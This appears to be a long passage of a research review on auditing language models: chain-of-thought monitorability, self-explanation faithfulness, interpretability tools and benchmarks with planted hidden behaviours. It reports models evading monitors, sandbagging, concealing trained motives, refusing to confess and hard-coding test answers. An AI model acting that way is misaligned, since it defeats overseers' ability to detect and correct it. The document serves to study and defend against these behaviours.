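Three OpenAI models then judged the analyses by majority vote. They had the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer, yet they graded only 42% of the analyses correctly. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the judges accepted DeepSeek-14B's false claim that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. The claim was false because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

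In the other experiment, which used the expert hints, a monitor perfectly separated 11 answers that the hint had changed from 11 that it had not. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so we can't learn anything about the trace from the monitor's success. Seven attempts to find a compact place in the network where the hint took effect failed.

The code experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. It doesn't show that monitors would miss a stated intention to do harm, because noticing such a statement is much easier than judging whether a security analysis is technically correct. The paper also acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish that the traces were faithful. Its narrower claim, that success on one property can't replace a test of the other, is well supported.

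The paper proposes that anyone making such a claim list each link from the model's computation to the trace, the answer and the monitor's verdict, and state whether they tested or assumed it. Its evidence would justify a university using the monitor to flag answers swayed by an appeal to authority in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer.

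Models have a harder time evading monitors when they can't do a task without writing out their reasoning, as Emmons and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). This protection weakens as models learn to do more without written steps or to control what they write.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits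 "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come largely from tests where OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show Astra's capabilities more than its tendencies. OpenAI also found that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because harmful actions such as approving failing code can require very little reasoning.

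A less informative trace also makes other safety measurements harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure of "metagaming", which is reasoning about how graders or monitors will treat an answer. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised that section to emphasise that the measure covers only metagaming the model writes in its chain of thought. If a later model scores lower, it may be thinking less about its graders or just writing less about them.

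Astra also uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI concludes in its overview that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

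## Testing explanations by what they let an observer predict

An overseer who doesn't know the true causes of a model's behaviour can still test an explanation by using it to predict what the model will do on a changed input, then running the model to check. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

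### How a failed prediction exposes an omission

An observer who reads that the code reviewer approves a change when the tests pass will predict that it rejects failing code. If the model approves failing code when logging is off, the wrong prediction shows that the explanation left something out, even if the observer doesn't know the true causes of the model's decisions. As with perturbation tests, this works only if at least one test case varies the omitted cause.

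The scoring can also hide an omission. For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write six or ten related questions, and an observer (a person or GPT-4) inferred the answer the explanation implied. If the explanation didn't imply an answer, they discarded the question. Precision was the share of the remaining questions on which the inferred answer matched the answer of the model being explained. A strict observer might decide that "it approves when the tests pass" implies nothing about failing code, and so discard the case that would have exposed the omission.

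On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (the correlation was at most about 0.02). However, the study didn't measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so the 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

### Self-explanations that help with ordinary decisions

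Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison by testing predictions first without a model's explanation of its answer and then with it. Each time, a predictor sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a similar one.

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 1/3, because the explanation has removed a third of the errors.

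The questions came from seven datasets and asked for a choice between two options, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The similar questions were other cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, which avoids the unnatural inputs that are a problem in many perturbation tests. Five language models acted as predictors.

All 18 models they tested gave explanations that helped, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. No explanation could have achieved 100%, because models don't always answer the same question the same way. A predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have gained only 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) makes a similar comparison with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as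 positive.

For 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues first called these explanations "egregiously" unfaithful and later "highly misleading". In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which would kill the men. An overseer who read only the first explanation would not have known that gender affected the choice.

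Most of the misleading explanations don't look like attempts to hide a bias. In an income-prediction task, they were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Still, explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on a diabetes dataset.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. They may be right, but about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had only the question and the answer to go on. Most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer, and such an account will omit whatever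 is specific to the model.

### Finding the causes of unexpected behaviour

Models sometimes do things for which a sensible account is wrong. CHIVE, a system that Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, finds such behaviours and investigates them by editing prompts. It has four steps:

1. Sample: the target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
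2. Screen: Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, and fixes a yes-or-no question for recognising each one.
3. Investigate: an agent tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit the target model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Verify: a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

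In one prompt, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number that is at least 0 and less than the first value, then adds the second value. With the values 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggested, even though it traced each step of the arithmetic correctly.

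CHIVE turns such experiments into claims for a predictor to judge. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep sampling noise from determining the labels, the researchers count a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters lowered the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Removing the surrounding program raised it by about 6 points, so that claim would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate by about 44 points, which falls between the thresholds, so that experiment yields no claim.

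### Tools that read activations gave no uplift

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools: NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation transcript and gave the probability that each claim was true, once without a tool and once with up to five uses of one. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors. A score of 1 means that true claims always got higher probabilities than false ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

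| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers still found no benefit after varying the number of tool uses and the number of tokens per use, and after having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings. They also found none when they repeated the test on a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning.

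The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. Among 479 true claims, the descriptions the predictor chose to read stated the causal link for 3 (0.6%). Describing every token of the transcript raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and added almost nothing to what the predictor could already learn from the transcript.

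The averages don't show a drop in accuracy on true claims, which matters for omissions. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. It therefore missed 37% of the real causes, up from 27%. One likely reason is that Opus treated a cause's absence from the descriptions as evidence that the cause had no effect.

That inference is sometimes correct. Gemma once recommended using a small model for a chatbot, though that model can't generate text. The descriptions didn't mention this limitation, so the predictor correctly expected that reminding Gemma what a chatbot has to do would not change its advice. In another case, Gemma read a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" and invented a story about secret charity. Changing "crew" to "fans" removed the charity from the story. But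 the description at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor wrongly became more confident that the word didn't matter.

### How far the negative result reaches

The predictors could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let them ablate features or edit prompts, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to interventions, which have provided the best evidence for many explanations. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could have achieved without interventions.

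The task is also a proxy for the questions overseers care about, since anyone who can run the model can try the edit instead of predicting the result. Overseers want these tools for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a model's behaviour. The researchers argue that failure on the checkable questions is a bad sign for the rest. It is some evidence, but the causes in CHIVE are mostly in the prompt, where a good reader can already see them. Tools can add more when the cause leaves no trace in the text, as with many planted behaviours, and the same kinds of tools have clearly helped there.

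A defender of NLAs could also reply that they are mainly useful for suggesting causes, not for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four of Anthropic's published cases, including the Russian answers to English prompts. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five guesses. For every case, the first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested in at least 60% of attempts. This weakens the claim that the tool was needed, although an investigator would still have needed to work out which guess was right.

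The researchers also filtered the behaviours, keeping only those with a concrete, reproducible cause. The result was the same on all 4,433 unfiltered claims, so these later filters don't explain it. But even the unfiltered set contains only behaviours that were common on the researchers' prompts and that a person or a model found surprising.

CHIVE could find the code reviewer's exception if the sample included an instance of it. Failing code with logging off makes up 0.05% of cases, so a sample of 4,714 prompts, the size used here, would have about a 91% chance of containing at least one such case. Approving failing code would look odd, and the agent might well try turning logging on. CHIVE would miss a trigger that never occurs in the sampled prompts.

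### Why self-explanations helped in one study and not in the other

Mayne and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which is part of the contrast. But Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors the self-explanations of two Qwen models, and these didn't help either. The predictors ranged from a small Gemma model to Opus 4.8, so the result can't be simply that the predictors were too strong to need help.

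A more convincing difference is the kind of behaviour each study explained. In the positive study, models made routine decisions from short lists of features, and the predictor knew what to watch when an explanation named the important ones. CHIVE selects behaviours because they are surprising. In one investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first in the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

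Popularity is a sensible reason for choosing a show, and another model would probably have given it too. Self-explanations are therefore likely to be more useful for predicting routine decisions than for investigating strange ones. Both studies also report averages, and Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not be enough when an overseer needs a worst-case guarantee.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

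Developers can run these experiments on a model and train it on the results. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical outputs, such as whether the next number they gave would be even. GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. A trained Llama model also predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it after training on the same facts about Llama. The method failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

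Binder and colleagues interpret Llama's advantage as introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the advantage could come from other differences between the models, such as their training data. Results in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) give this objection some support. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models, including Llama-3.1-8B itself, to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 76 out of 100 and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70, but its close relative Llama-3-8B scored 77. Similarity to the target seems to have helped at least as much as being the target.

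Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so the explanations it learns may describe an earlier version. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, addressed this with

loss = explanation loss + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets the penalty for behaving differently from the original model. They asked whether the model's response would change if they removed a cue, such as a hint or a statement of the user's role. The model's behaviour still shifted a little. Where its new behaviour disagreed with the old labels, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 63% to 82% of the time on three tasks, although it had trained only on the old labels. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model better. A developer may therefore not need to collect new labels after every round of training, provided that behaviour doesn't drift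 too far.

Those experiments varied cues that the researchers had chosen. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of CHIVE's more varied claims. Both became much better at judging new claims about themselves, and performed about as well as Opus 4.8 did when judging from the transcript. The improvement also carried over to planted hints, which were not part of the training.

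The improvement on hints was uneven. In one test, users added their own opinion to a question about who was in the wrong in a dispute, and the model was asked whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes". After training, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B answered "yes" in none of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict before training, and in only 11% of them after. The researchers also found no sign of introspection, because a different model trained on the same data predicted the target model's behavior equally well.

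These yes-or-no questions name a possible cause, so someone has to think of it first. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to explain their behaviour in their own words, which could bring up a cause nobody had suspected. This worked less well. The larger model got somewhat better at saying when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not. On new CHIVE investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations confidently described specific causes that were often wrong.

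## Tests with hidden behaviours planted in advance

CHIVE can examine only behaviours that appear on its sampled prompts and seem odd to someone. To measure how often investigators miss hidden causes, researchers train a secret rule or goal into a test model, give the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted, and check whether the investigator finds it.

### Why planting a cause makes omissions countable

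Nobody can measure recall on an ordinary model, but researchers who have planted a cause know at least one thing that a good explanation must mention. They can repeat the investigation many times and calculate

coverage = investigations that find the planted behaviour / all investigations

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives this as a reason for using planted behaviours, but warns that they may not represent behaviours in real models.

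The calculation covers only the planted cause. But the model that researchers start from already has its own quirks, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. If an investigator reports one of these instead, the true finding counts as a miss.

Coverage is also easy to inflate, since an investigator who always reports a hidden behaviour will never miss one. A good test therefore includes harmless models. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested the methods that Anthropic uses to audit models before release. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but a method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. The sabotaging models also had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

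### One motive behind dozens of odd habits

Marks and colleagues introduced a model with a hidden motive in 2025, and several teams have since investigated it. The motive concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Marks and colleagues planted the motive in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

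The model was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented paper from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor wins the game by discovering the objective that connects the model's habits of adding chocolate to recipes, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An auditor who correctly reports the habits but not the objective still loses. That omission matters most to an overseer, because a model that is optimizing for its reward model's scores may also behave in ways nobody has seen yet.

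Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams of people played the game without knowing what was planted, and three found the motive. People can't play twice, because they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic therefore built an agent from a language model and gave it chat access to the target, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data. The agent found the motive in 13% of investigations. It tended to fixate on early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These rates may be too high, because the researchers had used this game while developing the agent.

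Interpretability tools and the data search were both important for winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the SAE's contribution depended on its training data. Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own training data, including the documents about the invented paper, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. The first SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. Anthropic points out that in a real case such text might be extremely rare, or no particular text might be responsible.

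Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the game harder by training both their NLA and their SAE on general data only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it didn't know about the original game. Its report counted as a success only if it established that the target knew its habits matched documented reward-model biases. The auditor could not search the target's training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

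In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read descriptions of the activations across the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The SAE revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a habit to its motive, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

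The choice of layer made the NLA's task easier. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have this information. Even with this advantage, the agents missed the motive in at least 85% of investigations.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the invented paper, did better than agents that could search all the training data. Agents with only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the NLA did not help them further. Agents with all the data seemed to assume that the problem came from a later stage of training and mostly searched there.

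### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on a single planted motive can't show whether it works in general. AuditBench contains 56 models with 14 different behaviours, each planted in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, are visible in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

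Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess by showing them good examples of this and, for some models, also penalising confessions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target and use one additional set of tools, and at the end it made ten guesses. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

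With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and didn't look inside the target model. They raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The best of them had the target continue raw text, without the usual chat format. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with chat alone.

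Tools that read or changed activations had mixed results. The table compares the average success rate with five such tools to the rate with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Within 1 point of chat alone |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | −3.5 points |
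| Conversations | Confessions also penalised | −3.8 points |

These tools helped on the models in the top row, but on those in the bottom row, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Testing only the top row would therefore have given too favourable a view of the tools. The difference may be partly because the researchers tuned the tools on 12 models whose training against confession used only good examples.

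In one successful case, the target expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. The SAE helped because it showed features for AI governance and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to ask about AI policy.

But the same SAE produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model hard-coded test cases.

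Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. If we set aside investigators who would have found the behaviour anyway, then

coverage = chance that the tool shows useful evidence × chance that the investigator recognises what it means

For example, a hypothetical tool that shows useful evidence 80% of the time has a coverage of only 24% if the investigator recognises the evidence 30% of the time when it appears. An overseer can therefore miss a hidden behaviour even when the explanation contains the decisive clue.

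Investigator agents also ignored tools or got distracted by them. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could use plain text completion, it never did. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the target often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might avoid some of these mistakes, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

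Other failures probably have more to do with the tools. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. The SAE, for instance, was run on 50 general prompts and couldn't show a feature that was inactive on all of them. A tool that had the target write the user's side of the conversation did help. The target often invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

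### When asking the model would have been enough

In the case of AI regulation, the SAE raised the number of successes from 1 to 8, but two of the tools that only prompted the model in varied ways each reached 15. Prompting alone could therefore reveal the behaviour, and the SAE may have helped mainly by suggesting better questions to ask.

Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. If an investigator could have discovered a behaviour by questioning the model, a tool's apparent success may come from better questioning rather than from new information from inside the model. Overseers most need internal tools when questioning fails, so a test should show how well the tools perform in that case.

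The Pando benchmark controls the model's statements about itself. It uses 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B, each trained to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Every input has ten named fields, and each rule uses one to four of them. In one scenario, the question is whether to violate a safety policy, and the rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

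The models fall into three groups:

- Faithful: the model learned to give the true rule as its reason.
- No explanation: the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- Misleading: the model learned to cite a different rule that shares no fields with the true one. For example, it might mention the user's authorisation and trust score when the decision depended on oversight and logging.

An investigating model, GPT-5.1, received the target's decisions on ten random inputs, sometimes with one additional source of information about those inputs. It wrote a hypothesis about the target's decision rule, and a second model used this hypothesis to predict the target's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

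| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself faithfully, its explanation was more useful than any internal tool. When it gave no explanation or a misleading one, the gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points, and SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The margins of error are about 2 points either way, so small differences in the table mean little.

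To find out why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each tool gave higher scores to fields that were part of the rule. The gradient methods did this fairly well, while SAE scores were no better than chance. An overseer can learn from an SAE that the model represents logging as off without learning whether the decision depends on it. Gradients come closer to measuring that dependence.

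Knowing which fields matter was not enough to predict the decisions. For rules with four fields, RelP made the investigator much better at identifying the relevant fields, but its prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The investigator also needed to know the threshold for each field and how the fields combined, which it could rarely infer from ten examples. An automated research agent then spent about 25 hours on 78 attempts to improve the tools, but raised accuracy by only another 1 to 2 points.

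Finding the deciding features with gradients is easier here than in many real models. Pando uses rules chosen to split the inputs roughly evenly, so every field in a rule affects a large share of decisions. It has no rare exception like the code reviewer's, so its results don't contradict the earlier examples in which gradient scores missed the deciding feature.

### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on the benefit of any tool. Let D be the ten known decisions, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If A is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always sees X as well, then

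0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output would reduce uncertainty about the decision for someone who already had everything else. If the output only repeats what the model's explanation made clear, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best prediction.

For scale, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss is about 0.69 in the units used here. A tool that provides 0.005 units of new information can add at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

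It also applies to a perfect predictor, which has already learned everything possible from the ten decisions. Real investigators haven't, so a tool can help them by presenting old information more clearly. Pando gives an example of how much they miss. A simple program searched for decision rules that fitted the ten decisions and let them vote on each new input. In the misleading group it predicted 78.5% of decisions correctly without looking inside the model, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%. The program had the advantage of being designed for rules of this type, but its success means that a gain over GPT-5.1 alone doesn't prove that a tool found something the decisions could not have revealed.

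### Do the results carry over to natural behaviours?

An overseer wants to know how often a tool would reveal a behaviour that nobody planted. Coverage on planted behaviours could be a poor guide to this, and internal tools did not help with the natural behaviours in CHIVE.

These tests are open to doubt partly because planting a behaviour can leave unusually visible traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received further training on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. The averaged differences contained readable traces of the narrow subject, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

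For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about a cake-baking method. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

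Every training example shares the same subject, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits by learning to keep that subject slightly active all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. A natural behaviour that emerges from varied training data may leave no such trace, so a tool that performs well on planted behaviours could miss it.

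This helps explain why AuditBench's results depended so much on how the behaviours were planted, although it is unlikely to be the whole reason. Across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a fault that arose naturally, so neither figure is a good estimate of coverage in a real audit.

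Planted tests can also make tools look worse than they are. The SAEs in AuditBench and Pando came from existing collections for the original models, so they could not have learned features that appeared when the behaviour was planted. A developer could instead train an SAE on the finished model. The planted behaviour may also be unusually hard to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) caution that training models directly to conceal their abilities may make them harder to detect than models that develop the behaviour by accident. Their auditors correctly classified at most two of five models that either concealed their abilities or served as harmless decoys.

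Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted behaviours are still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to find a complicated one in a large model. This is reasonable for tools like circuit tracing, which are meant to recover this kind of rule. But it assumes that planted behaviours are easier to find in every relevant way, and the mismatched dictionaries are a reason to be less sure that this holds for SAEs.

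The most direct way to check is to test one method on both kinds of behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method that trains the model a little and watches how quickly it learns. An auditor collects obvious examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but allows only a small random share of the trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden circumstance should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. The measure is

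recovered elicitability = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training

The researchers first planted five behaviours, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, that appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the altered models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the numbers succeeded for all five behaviours. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their original version, even though the training examples were merely related to the planted behaviours. These were favourable cases because the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

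The researchers then tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma-3-27B sometimes expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while two similar models don't. Limited training brought out the distress much more easily in Gemma than in the other two. Another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any. After training on 5% of the numbers, its recovered elicitability for this behaviour was 0.64. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that a large search had never found in the model.

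This is some of the better evidence that a method can work on both planted and natural behaviours, but comparing different behaviours has a weakness. A model may be slow to learn to recommend hard drugs because of its safety training, rather than because it lacks a hidden tendency to do so. Comparing the same behaviour across models avoids this problem but introduces others, because the models differ in many ways. Kane and colleagues also didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

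The method is useful to an overseer mainly because it doesn't require knowing what triggers the behaviour. Suppose someone trains the code reviewer on examples of approving failing code, with no mention of logging. If it learns much faster than a similar reviewer without the exception, it probably already approves failing code in some situation, which an explanation mentioning only the tests would leave out. The overseer could then start looking for the trigger. But the overseer must first suspect that the reviewer approves failing code in order to know what examples to train it on.

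## Whether an explanation that shows no danger is evidence of safety

Suppose an overseer gets a clean explanation, meaning one that mentions nothing dangerous, and concludes that nothing dangerous is there. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The explanation is accurate.
2. If a dangerous feature were driving the behaviour, the explanation would show it.
3. The explanation shows no dangerous feature.
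4. So no dangerous feature is driving the behaviour.

Most faithfulness tests, including ablation and sufficiency tests, provide evidence that an explanation is accurate. They don't show that the explanation would have included a dangerous feature if the model had one. Evidence of that coverage has to come from models that do have a dangerous feature.

Accuracy also matters less to the argument than it seems. If an explanation would show any dangerous feature the model had, and it shows none, then the model has none, even if other parts of the explanation are wrong. Accuracy helps mainly by making the explanation less likely to give a dangerous feature a harmless name.

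Even a sound version of the argument covers only the behaviour the overseer asked about. For example, an explanation that shows no danger in one ordinary approval by the code reviewer doesn't rule out its logging exception.

### How much a clean result should change an overseer's mind

Coverage is rarely 0 or 1, so a clean result usually makes a hidden feature less likely without ruling it out. Let p be the probability that the model has a dangerous feature before anyone looks at the explanation, c the coverage, and f the false alarm rate, which is how often the method seems to show a dangerous feature in a model that has none. By Bayes' rule,

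probability of a hidden feature after a clean result = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous feature, a method with 60% coverage and a 5% false alarm rate will give a clean result to 40 of those 100 and to 855 of the other 900. So 40 of the 895 clean results, or about 4.5%, are wrong. The table shows how this percentage changes with coverage, for a prior probability of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

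| Coverage | Probability of a dangerous feature after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 57% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 68% |

With 5% coverage, a clean result is almost as likely when the model has a dangerous feature as when it doesn't, so the overseer learns very little from it, even if the explanation is accurate. If the overseer initially puts the probability of a dangerous feature at 10%, the method would need coverage of about 99.1% for a clean result to lower that probability to one in a thousand.

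When a method has 60% coverage, an alarm is much more informative than a clean result. An alarm is also easier to follow up, because the overseer knows which feature to ablate.

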